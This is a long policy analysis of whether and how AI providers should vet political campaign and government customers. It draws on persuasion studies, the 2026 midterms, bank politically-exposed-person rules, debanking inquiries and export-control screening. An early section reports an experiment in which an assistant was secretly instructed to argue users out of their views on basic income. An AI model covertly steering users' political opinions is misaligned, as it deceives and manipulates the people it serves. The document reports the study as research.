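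According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the pro-Trump bot in Lin and colleagues' study was less accurate than the pro-Harris one. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that such differences can arise even when a model is instructed to stay truthful, because models have better information on some subjects than others. Screening for bad intentions could miss this risk, since a campaign could ask for the most convincing case for its tax plan, intend no deception, and still send thousands of voters a false statistic.

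#### Personal data

Tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less than many people expected. In the 2025 study, giving models details such as a participant's views, age and party added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) argues that microtargeting has worked in various settings and that language models could remove the expense of profiling people and writing to each of them separately.

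Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chats changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign that knows who its supporters are could use the same technique for ordinary political work, such as getting them to donate or turn out.

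#### How long the effects lasted

The effects faded, but not completely. In the 2025 issue study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' study lasted more than a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, a median of ten months later, with the people who had chatted with AI or human experts. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to too little to detect. A campaign that chats with voters in the last week before the election would lose much less of the effect than one that starts in the spring.

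### Why voters are harder to reach than participants

All of these studies paid people to have the conversation. A voter can delete the text, and usually does.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much an AI assistant can covertly change users' views. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota several weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end. The single open chat moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks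 of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the open chat would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by one.

The covert version failed partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. By the end 40% had still never seen it. But people whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise it were no more persuaded, so lack of exposure doesn't explain everything. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is much weaker than nine minutes of argument. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

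The experiment imitates an AI company that manipulates its own users, which a campaign customer usually can't do. A campaign's chatbot can raise the election in its first message, but it still has to get a reply, and people seem to dislike being asked. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. In both countries, people found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than outreach by a person, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. There was no clear effect on whether they said they would take part, so disapproval may not stop everyone from answering. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, also found that people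 were harder to persuade when they thought the model was politically biased.

The number of votes a campaign gains from a chatbot depends heavily on how many voters reply. In a hypothetical case, a campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 voters, 2% of them hold a real conversation with it, and one in twenty of those changes their vote. The campaign gains 100 votes. If 10% held a conversation, it would gain 500 with the same model. A provider can learn a lot from survey experiments about how often a conversation changes a vote, but almost nothing about how many voters will hold one.

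### How campaigns used AI in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found a sharp rise in AI-made ads. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that spending on these ads reached at least $137 million, up from less than $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI, and only 27% of them carried a disclaimer. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that the count stopped on 11 October, so it misses the last weeks before the vote.

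The dollar figure covers what campaigns spent on running the ads, which may have cost very little to make. The count is also certainly too low. The Wesleyan Media Project's September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), explains that researchers looked for news reports, AI disclaimers and visuals that appeared artificial. This method would miss an ad whose script came from a chatbot, or a well-made fake that nobody reported.

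AI became a routine part of campaigns' behind-the-scenes work. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, the industry's trade body, in which 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% the year before. Nearly half used it several times a day. Consultants mostly describe using it for ordinary tasks, such as drafting scripts and fundraising emails, recording voiceovers and analysing data.

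Some campaigns also let AI talk to voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running against a Republican congressman in West Virginia. His team used chatbots to text voters, though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns used these tools to hear from more voters than they otherwise could, and sometimes to persuade them. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, a Republican operative said AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were coming.

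Republican advertisers placed 81% of the AI-made ads and Democrats 12%. The gap was narrower among consultants, with 64% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats using AI daily. Republicans also polled simulated voters, AI agents built to resemble the people in a given area, to test ads and guess at reactions to the news. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini, which fitted its existing tools. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters view the technology more favourably, partly because their leaders have backed it. A provider that had banned or slowed AI-made ads in 2026 would have hurt Republicans far more than Democrats, even with a neutrally worded rule.

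### What the results suggest

AI-made ads do not appear to have had much effect on November's election results. In a post-election assessment, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) notes that Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the cycle and won his Senate race. Republicans, who used the ads most, lost heavily at every level.

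This is weak evidence about any single ad. Elections have no control group, and Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. Republicans also had many other reasons to lose seats. But if AI-made ads moved the vote by several points, the results of the party that ran most of them would probably show some sign of it. The result also fits earlier research that found small effects from political advertising of all kinds.

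Voters did not turn to chatbots for advice in large numbers either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People mostly asked chatbots political questions about facts, such as the date of the election, and seldom asked whom to vote for. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures from late September, in which about one in 200 US conversations with Claude was about elections or voting. These numbers could rise by 2028.

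AI-made ads could also erode public trust, a slower harm that wouldn't show up in the results. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI made this worse. Ridout worries that voters will stop believing anything, which would also let a politician dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Trust had been falling for years before AI-made ads appeared, and nobody has measured how much they contribute. In a poll by the consultants' association's foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate.

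### The case for giving campaigns access

Cheap AI tools may most help candidates with few resources. A senator seeking re-election can already pay for speechwriters, pollsters and a lawyer to check every mailing, while a first-time candidate for the state legislature may have only a couple of friends helping. A model that drafts leaflets, translates them into Spanish and answers voters' questions does work that the newcomer could never have hired staff to do. Parsi faced a difficult race in West Virginia, and his team used AI texting to reach people it would otherwise have missed. Small parties and campaigns against a well-funded ballot measure are in a similar position.

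Heightened screening would be hardest on campaigns, especially new ones. A national party can send company records to a provider within a day and wait two weeks for an answer. A candidate who entered the race in September may not have a registered organisation yet, and two weeks could be a third of the campaign. Careful vetting could therefore protect incumbents, including those a provider has most reason to worry about.

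The evidence that AI helps outsiders compete is weak, though. The 220 ads in the Wesleyan count cost an average of about $620,000 each to run, which few outsiders can afford. That figure partly reflects the project's focus on ad spending, which doesn't capture a challenger's free videos on social media. But it also shows that AI makes ads cheaper to produce without making airtime cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could help grassroots groups compete with richer rivals, or could instead help whoever can afford the best models and the most contact with voters. They also think power could shift to the AI companies themselves, which could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

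The risk of giving one side an advantage is a strong reason against refusing campaigns as a class or admitting some only after a long delay. Rival campaigns' efforts partly cancel out when both sides use similar tools, but not when a provider admits one side first. American courts also protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, reasoning that voters need to hear from candidates and that officials can't be trusted to decide which candidates deserve a hearing. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private company is free to turn a campaign away, but the same distrust applies fairly well to a handful of companies with commercial interests in who wins.

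The counterargument is that providers can let campaigns use AI for drafting and translation without allowing every other use. A challenger has little legitimate use for a lifelike fake of an opponent, and banning such fakes hurts challengers no more than incumbents. Deciding whether to allow persuasive chat is harder, because it's the tool most useful to a campaign without volunteers and also the one most likely to spread confidently stated errors to people who can't check them.

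### Who does the deceiving

Extra checks on campaigns may be useful because official campaigns, and not only shadowy groups, have faked videos in the 2026 races. Mike Collins, a Republican running for Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake in November 2025 in which Senator Jon Ossoff appeared to support a government shutdown and to say he had only seen a farm on Instagram. Collins defended it by saying his team was "doing it just like the White House". In Texas, an ad from Ken Paxton showed a fake version of his opponent, Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. The Texas Tribune (2026) found candidates using AI to mock their opponents in that state's primaries, after a bill to require disclosure had failed.

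Outside groups did similar things with less to lose. Citizens for Sanity, which is not a candidate's campaign, posted six AI ads about Talarico within several days and did not answer PolitiFact's questions about them. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that in 2024, Facebook ads from an account called "Progress 2028" appeared to come from the Harris campaign and attributed policies to Harris that she did not hold. A group backed by Elon Musk and other donors paid for the ads, which drew millions of views from swing states. This impersonation did not require AI. Foreign operators conceal their identities even more. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI caught Iranian operatives who had tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven reporters who didn't exist.

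It's hard to say which of these deceives the most, because anonymous posts are harder to find than signed ads. They differ more clearly in accountability. When Collins released his video, Ossoff's campaign could name him, respond, and ask Georgians to hold it against him. Nobody could do that to "Progress 2028" until reporters traced the money. A campaign acting under its own name also has the least reason to attempt the most harmful deceptions, such as sending out a false polling date the night before an election, because it would face the scandal and perhaps prosecution. Those deceptions suit a front group, a foreign service, or a consultant acting alone, as Kramer said he had.

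So a provider that checks only declared campaigns will mostly be examining customers whom voters, opponents and the press already watch. It will probably have to identify undeclared campaign users by their requests, as with the state-linked users. Verifying a customer's identity can still help the provider interpret a request. A request for a lifelike video of Talarico in a church might come from his own media team, a comedian or Paxton's campaign, and it could be acceptable from his team but deceptive from Paxton's. A provider that had verified the media team could let it generate videos of its own candidate and refuse the same request from everyone else.

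## Checking who the customer is: what banks do

Banks have checked their customers for decades, because criminals need banks to make stolen money look legitimate. They also apply special rules to politicians and senior officials, who might take bribes or steal public money. These rules don't treat a ministry or an army as a suspicious customer, so an AI provider that is wary of governments can't simply copy them.

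### The bank procedure

Suppose a company called Northfield Advisory asks a London bank for an account to receive consulting fees. The bank works through six steps, though it may do several at once.

1. It identifies the customer. The bank collects Northfield's legal name, address and registration number and checks them against documents or an official register.
2. It finds the owners and controllers. The bank needs to know the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. Northfield belongs to a holding company, and the holding company belongs to a woman whose husband is another country's transport minister.
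3. It rates the risk, based on the type of customer, the countries involved, and the product and how the bank delivers it.
4. It applies enhanced due diligence if the rating is high. The bank asks what the account is for and where the money comes from, and might ask to see the consulting contracts.
5. It monitors the account. If Northfield said it would earn £10,000 a month and £2 million arrives from a road-building firm, the bank should notice and ask why.
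6. It reports suspicions to the country's financial intelligence unit, a public body that collects and analyses such reports. The bank usually may not tell the customer.

A bank that reports a customer doesn't necessarily close the account. International standards don't require it to, and the authorities sometimes ask the bank to keep the account open for a while. AI providers' threat reports mostly describe bans, which stop the misuse on that account but also prevent the provider from seeing what the user does next.

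### Who counts as politically exposed

A bank would run extra checks on Northfield's owner because of her husband's job. The rule comes from Recommendation 12 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets the global standards against money laundering. It covers politically exposed persons (PEPs), people who hold or have held a prominent public function. FATF's guidance, *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* (2013), gives examples such as heads of government, senior politicians, judges, generals, executives of state-owned companies and important party officials. The term doesn't cover middle-ranking or junior staff.

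The same checks extend to family members and close associates, since a corrupt minister can put money in someone else's name. A bank should treat even a foreign official's baby son as politically exposed for as long as the parent is. The definition's examples don't include candidates, and someone running for the first time, with no public post or senior party role, would generally fall outside it.

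An official is foreign or domestic depending on which country gave them the post, whatever their nationality or address. A French minister is a domestic PEP to a bank in Paris and a foreign one to a bank in London. Banks must always treat foreign PEPs as high risk. For domestic PEPs and senior people at international organisations, banks first assess the risk from factors such as seniority and control over public money. They can treat those who are low risk like any other customer.

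For foreign PEPs, and for other PEPs it rates as high risk, the bank must get a senior manager's approval before opening or continuing the account. It must also take reasonable steps to establish the person's source of wealth (how they came by everything they own) and source of funds (where the money in this account comes from). If a minister on a modest salary owns a £6 million house, the bank has to try to find out how the minister came to own it, even if every deposit in the account is clearly salary. The bank must also monitor the account more closely for as long as it stays open.

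FATF warns banks not to scrutinize an official's wealth less just because officials in that country are expected to be rich. Banks should check whether the official can reasonably explain the wealth. But FATF also insists that the checks are preventive and don't imply guilt. It says that refusing customers simply because they are politically exposed persons (PEPs) is "contrary to the letter and spirit of Recommendation 12".

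Identifying politically exposed customers takes work. FATF advises governments against publishing lists of names, which soon go out of date after elections and reshuffles, and prefers lists of positions. Banks can ask customers whether they are politically exposed but can't rely on the answer. FATF warns that if a government gives no guidance on which posts count, the political preferences or business interests of a bank's senior managers may influence the decision. AI providers have no official guidance of this kind, so they face the same problem.

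### How banks treat public bodies

All of these rules concern people. A ministry has no personal wealth to explain, and in a typical corruption case it is the victim. The European Union's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive lists "public administrations or enterprises" among the signs of a potentially lower-risk customer, alongside companies listed on a stock exchange. The starting assumption is therefore favourable, but this is only one factor, and a bank can still rate a particular public body as high risk.

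US regulators are also more lenient towards their own country's officials. In a 2020 joint statement, the Federal Reserve and four other agencies wrote that they do not interpret the term "politically exposed persons" (PEPs) to include US public officials. These regulators therefore don't count a US senator as a PEP, while a bank in London has to treat the same senator as a foreign PEP.

So an AI provider can't cite banking as a precedent for screening governments as such. Banks look for officials who abuse their posts for private gain, while the AI misuse that worries people most is a state using its official powers against its own population. A ministry doing this could pass every identity check because it is who it claims to be.

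Banks' reasons for screening domestic officials less strictly don't apply well to AI providers either. A bank can more easily judge what a local minister should earn, and corrupt officials tend to hide money abroad. An AI provider also knows its home government better than a foreign one. But a government that wants to watch or intimidate people has the most power over those within its borders, and the provider's home government is best placed to punish the provider for refusing.

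FATF says banks should consider whether a domestic official's post would let them weaken their own country's anti-money-laundering rules, as a head of state or key minister might. Of FATF's risk factors for domestic officials, this one fits governments best. For an AI provider, the equivalent would be an agency whose leaders can weaken the courts or inspectors that oversee it.

### What the checks achieve

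Nobody knows how much money laundering the checks prevent, because criminals who give up leave no record. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. Seizures understate the benefit, since the checks presumably deter some criminals from using banks, but a lot of criminal money evidently still gets through.

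For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers, some resembling corrupt officials or terrorist financiers, and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies. They asked for companies that couldn't be traced to them. Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, including 22% that didn't ask for any. A bank trying to find the owner of a company like Northfield may depend on such a firm's records. An AI provider that accepts a company registration as proof of identity has the same weakness.

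FATF found that in many past corruption cases, the bank learned fairly early that its customer was politically exposed and still didn't apply the extra measures. Better identification wouldn't have helped in those cases. Banks probably failed to act partly because rich officials can be profitable clients. Ministries with large AI contracts are profitable clients for AI providers too.

### How UK firms treat politicians

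British politicians have complained for years that banks demand too much information from them or refuse them accounts. Parliament told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, to investigate. The FCA's *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2024) examined 15 firms, which together held about 60% of the market for main current accounts.

Refusals were rare. The 15 firms had 8,234 UK PEPs as customers and 10,989 of their relatives and associates. In the year to June 2023, they turned away or dropped about 0.7% of the PEPs and 0.6% of the relatives and associates, always giving financial crime as the reason. Some of these customers had not supplied the documents the firm wanted. One firm accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, so a customer's chances of being turned away or dropped depended heavily on which firm they used.

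The refusal rate doesn't count people who gave up halfway or waited weeks for an answer. When the FCA wrote to more than 1,000 PEPs, only 65 replied, most of them parliamentarians, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. They complained mainly about excessive requests and about refusals or closures with little explanation. The FCA also read 40 customer files and found one clearly disproportionate request during a later review. The firm already knew enough about a long-standing customer's wealth but contacted the customer repeatedly, and then the customer's employer. Forty files from five firms can't rule out a wider problem, but they suggest that excessive questioning was not routine.

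The firms did worse at deciding who counted as a PEP. Seven of the 15 defined PEPs or their relatives and associates more widely than the FCA expected. One included international sports officials, and another treated party candidates and union representatives as close associates of a PEP because of their professional connection. Firms were also slow to stop treating people as PEPs. Two had a policy of never reclassifying anyone who had held a post such as head of state, and one still classified a customer as a PEP after four years of inactivity in the role.

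Some firms also checked too little. One did too few checks on the money of two customers it had rated as high risk, and nine of the 15 firms had weaknesses in how senior managers approved or oversaw these accounts. A firm can easily run unnecessary checks on a backbencher's sister and still miss a risky customer, because the label triggers the checks whether or not the person poses a risk.

The UK relaxed its law further on 10 January 2024. Firms must now start by assuming that a UK PEP presents a lower risk than a foreign one, and do less checking if nothing else raises the risk. The FCA had been giving similar advice since 2017, so the problem was more in how firms applied the guidance. *The treatment of politically exposed persons for anti-money laundering purposes* (FCA, 2025) kept most of that guidance and clarified, among other things, that non-executive board members of civil service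 departments are not PEPs.

An AI provider that created a tier for "political customers" would probably see the same drift. Staff face blame for missing a dangerous customer but seldom for annoying a harmless one, so a category that starts with national parties could soon include a tenants' union that endorses candidates. Clear written limits and a date for reviewing each customer's tier would help. Giving customers reasons for decisions would also help. Five of the 15 UK firms communicated refusals or closures badly, and one used a template telling customers it couldn't say why it had closed their account.

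### Accounts closed over politics

In the United States, the dispute is mainly about "debanking", when a bank refuses or drops a customer. President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking in August 2025. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*, the order directs regulators to identify banks whose past or current policies encouraged debanking over political beliefs, religious beliefs or lawful business, and to remedy that debanking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked the nine largest banks it supervises for documents going back to 2020.

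In preliminary findings, OCC (2025) listed nine kinds of customer that banks had restricted between 2020 and 2023, often out of concern for their own reputations. Most were industries, such as coal, firearms and private prisons. The list also included political action committees and parties, because several banks had limited lending and other services that would support a candidate's or party's campaign. Banks also have an ordinary financial reason to hesitate over lending to campaigns, which can lose, run out of money and shut down.

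The OCC counted extra review or higher-level approval as a restriction, even if the customer might still get the account. FATF requires much the same measures for high-risk officials. So a regulator can treat heightened screening as discrimination in itself, and a provider can't assume it is safe just because it never refuses anyone.

The OCC released its final report in October 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes cases on both sides of politics. PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away a gun rights group, organisations supporting abortion rights, and a public education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined services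 to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records.

In the agency's announcement, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), its head, Jonathan Gould, calls the report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had discriminated. The individual cases are good evidence because they come from the banks' own files. The general charge is weaker, since the OCC couldn't determine how common the practice was and some of its cases didn't show that politics had caused a refusal. TD Bank, for instance, worried about an anti-immigration group's views when considering it for a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it didn't qualify. The president who ordered the inquiry had also accused the banks of discriminating before it began, and in January 2026 he sued JPMorgan, alleging that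 it had closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies.

Banks reply that the law obliges them to vet customers for financial crime, so a decision that looks political may have been ordinary compliance. The OCC accepts that money-laundering rules can justify a refusal but warns that banks could use them as a "pretext". Outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal was compliance or pretext, because the bank doesn't give its reasons. JPMorgan also argued that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the whole industry too cautious. That argument has some merit, because a bank can get into trouble with its regulator for keeping a risky customer and, since 2025, for dropping one.

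Much of the trouble came from banks screening for reputation. In 2013, FATF had told supervisors to make sure banks don't confuse the risk of embarrassment with the risk that a customer will launder money. According to the OCC, the nine banks mostly lacked clear standards for judging reputational risk, so employees' own politics could influence decisions. Banks' judgments about reputation also change with the government. Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the OCC found that the underlying reputational risk had barely changed. The OCC and another regulator have proposed to stop bank examiners from criticising banks over reputation.

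An AI provider that screens campaigns will face the same temptation to refuse unpopular customers, because selling to an unpopular party causes bad press whether or not the party misuses the model. To defend its decisions later, a provider needs criteria based on specific harms, such as impersonating voters, and a record showing that it applied them.

### A proposal to check the customers of computing companies

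In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require these checks for the biggest renters of computing power, partly to close a gap in export controls. The controls limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. The proposal came before most of today's questions about government and campaign customers.

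The scheme would apply to customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing and can convert these to operations, so they wouldn't need to read anyone's data. They would verify these customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The US Commerce Department would run the scheme and adjust the threshold as training became more efficient. Egan and Heim preferred this to banning cloud access for Chinese customers, partly because cloud access, unlike an exported chip, can be withdrawn at any time.

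The US government began to adopt part of the idea. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month as the paper, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training powerful models. The department published draft rules for checking cloud customers in January 2024 but hadn't finalised them when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

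Even if Congress had passed the proposal in full, it would have done little about the customers discussed here, because it covers developing AI models, not using them. A party can send voters a million messages, or a police force can profile a city, using a finished model and far less computing power than it takes to train one. Measuring computing power works for finding AI developers because they can't avoid using a lot of it. No similar measure identifies customers who misuse a finished model, so a provider has to look at identity or content.

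### How many innocent campaigns a screen would flag

Even a fairly accurate screen flags mostly innocent customers when misuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 2,000 declared campaign accounts, 20 of which misuse the model. Its screen catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,980, so it flags 16 accounts that misuse the model and 99 that don't.

| | Misuse the model | Don't misuse it | Total |
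|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 99 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 1,881 | 1,885 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only 16 of the 115 flagged accounts, or 14%, belong to guilty campaigns. If the provider suspends every flagged account, it cuts off about six innocent campaigns for each guilty one, perhaps in the last weeks before an election. The screen is much more useful if a person reviews each flagged account first, because that means reviewing 115 accounts instead of 2,000. At two hours each, two people would need about three weeks, which is a long time for a campaign to wait if the provider limits its access in the meantime.

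Reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged accounts that are guilty more than catching more offenders does. If the screen caught all 20 guilty accounts but still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, 17% of the flagged accounts would be guilty. If it caught the same 16 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, the share would be about 45%.

So far in this example, everyone who misuses the model has declared themselves a campaign. Now suppose that front groups, foreign operators, consultants on personal subscriptions and others use another 100 accounts to do the same kind of harm without declaring themselves campaigns. Screening the declared campaigns still catches 16 harmful accounts, but that is now 16 out of 120, or 13%. Even a perfect screen of declared campaigns would catch only 20.

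A provider that monitored everyone would need to catch only a quarter of the 120 to find 30, but it would have to search far more accounts. If it had ten million accounts and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would have roughly 10,000 innocent accounts to review. It could reduce that number by looking first for signs specific to elections, such as one account writing as hundreds of different voters, and then checking who is behind the accounts it finds. Banks similarly ask more about a customer after an unusual payment.

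The real share of harm that comes from declared customers is unknown. If declared campaigns did most of the harm, screening them would be worthwhile even with many false alarms. But most known cases of state-linked misuse came from users who hadn't identified themselves as government customers, which suggests that the undeclared share could be large, at least for governments.

### What AI providers can borrow from banks

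Bank screening, like any screening by customer, depends on four conditions: the customer's identity must predict misuse, the screener must be able to see enough, the refused customer must lack an easy substitute, and the law must support the refusal. AI providers are in a weaker position than banks on all four.

FATF bases its rule on case studies in which officials abused their positions, and banks can see why a procurement minister is more likely to be offered bribes than a dentist. AI providers have examples of state misuse but don't know how common it is, and there is no public evidence that registered campaigns misuse models more than advertising agencies do. They can still copy how banks handle domestic officials. Banks assess these customers because they hold office, but the result depends on what they control and who oversees them. An AI provider that did the same would treat most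 public bodies as ordinary customers.

Banks also have more relevant information about what their customers are doing than AI providers have. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and the bank can compare it with what the customer said to expect. An AI provider can do this to some extent on its own service, for example by checking whether a campaign that signed up to draft speeches has started producing fake news sites. But the provider often can't tell a request's purpose from its text, and it may see no requests at all if the model runs on the customer's own network. For those sales, a provider can require written approval from a senior manager, as banks do, which at least makes someone answerable for the decision.

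The search for the beneficial owner is probably the most useful bank practice for an AI provider to copy. FATF warns that corrupt officials use companies, lawyers and relatives to keep their names off accounts. A political consultancy or a small software contractor can likewise hide that the real customer is a party or security service. Asking "who are you buying this for?" is easy, and a lie gives the provider a clear reason to close the account later.

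A corrupt official refused by one bank should meet similar checks at the next, because more than 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to the FATF standards. Some countries also let banks warn each other about customers they have dropped. A customer refused by an AI provider can more easily go elsewhere, though this also makes mistaken refusals less harmful. A candidate can usually replace one company's chatbot with another's, but can hardly run a campaign without a bank account.

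Legal backing is still the biggest difference between banks and AI providers, though even banks aren't fully protected by the law. FATF acknowledges that powerful clients may retaliate against a bank that refuses or reports them. It tells supervisors to watch for this, but AI providers have no such supervisor.

An AI provider also has no obvious place to report its suspicions. A bank reports to a financial intelligence unit, which works tolerably well because the official under suspicion usually doesn't control the unit. An AI provider that suspected the police could report to an independent inspector or a legislative committee instead. If it had promised the customer secrecy, the contract might need to allow such reports.

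## Checking who will use the model and for what: what exporters do

Exporters of sensitive goods have a problem more like an AI provider's than banks do, because exporters have to ask what a state will do with the product.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have civilian uses as well as military or police uses. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the purpose.

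### How an exporter screens a sale

Suppose an Ohio company makes fingerprint-matching software, and a distributor abroad orders it for a police force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Steps for Using the EAR* (2019) explains, step by step, how to apply the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In simplified form, the company does the following.

1. It classifies the item by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled item a number and a reason for control.
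2. It checks the destination. The reason for control determines which countries need a licence, so the company may be free to ship to one country and need permission for its neighbour.
3. It checks the end user, the party that will finally use the item, by searching government lists for everyone involved in the sale.
4. It checks the end use, the purpose the item will serve. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains, some restrictions on users and purposes apply even to items that aren't on the control list.
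5. It looks for warning signs, which exporters call red flags.
6. It applies for a licence if it needs one and no exception covers the sale.

Fingerprint software is on the US export control list for human rights reasons, along with polygraphs, stun guns and restraints. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023), officials reviewing a license application consider the end user, the end use, the risk that someone diverts the item, and any safeguards the exporter offers. Since October 2020 they have considered human rights for almost everything on the list, not only police equipment.

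The fifth step is the easiest for an AI provider to copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists 29 red flags in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. Examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer turning down routine installation and training, and a customer giving a freight company as the final destination. An AI provider might similarly question why a tourism board wants software for matching names to faces, or why a reseller lists itself as the only user of a 5,000-person account.

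An exporter that sees no red flags can generally rely on what the customer says. Banks are stricter and verify every customer's identity. Once a red flag appears, the exporter has to investigate, and if it can't resolve the concern, it should drop the sale or take the facts to BIS. It also must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing what they want the product for. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding unfavorable information as an aggravating factor when it penalizes a company.

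Hospitals and law firms handle confidential material, so AI providers have legitimate reasons to let customers switch off data storage and human review. But when a police intelligence unit uses the same setting, the effect is much like self-blinding, because the provider has chosen to give up information that would have raised a red flag.

### Listed buyers, armies and allies

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, public bodies and people that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters usually need a licence to send them controlled items, and often uncontrolled ones too. BIS refuses many of these applications. The list includes Chinese government bodies involved in abuses against Uyghurs. It has also included companies whose technology helped governments target journalists and opposition politicians.

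A separate rule covers military end users in a few countries, including China and Russia. It defines "military" broadly enough to include national police and intelligence services. BIS names some military end users but warns that its list is incomplete, so exporters must determine for themselves whether an unlisted buyer qualifies. In July 2024 BIS proposed a further category for foreign security services, defined by powers such as arresting, detaining and monitoring people. That definition would suit an AI provider better than "government" does, because it covers an interior ministry's police but not its fire brigade.

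#### Companies that listed parties own

A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS issued its Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to stop this. The rule automatically restricts any company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties, counting their shares together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If one listed company owned 30% of a customer and another owned 25%, the customer would be restricted because their combined share is 55%.

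BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade truce with China. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the suspension restored the older standard, under which a listing covers a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027.

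Exporters can't ignore ownership during the suspension. BIS still counts it as a red flag if a new customer shares senior managers with a listed company, or orders a product the exporter originally designed for one. But the suspension shows the risk of an AI provider borrowing the government's list of bad customers. A subsidiary that was off limits in October 2025 became acceptable in November because of a trade deal, though the subsidiary itself hadn't changed.

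#### Allied governments

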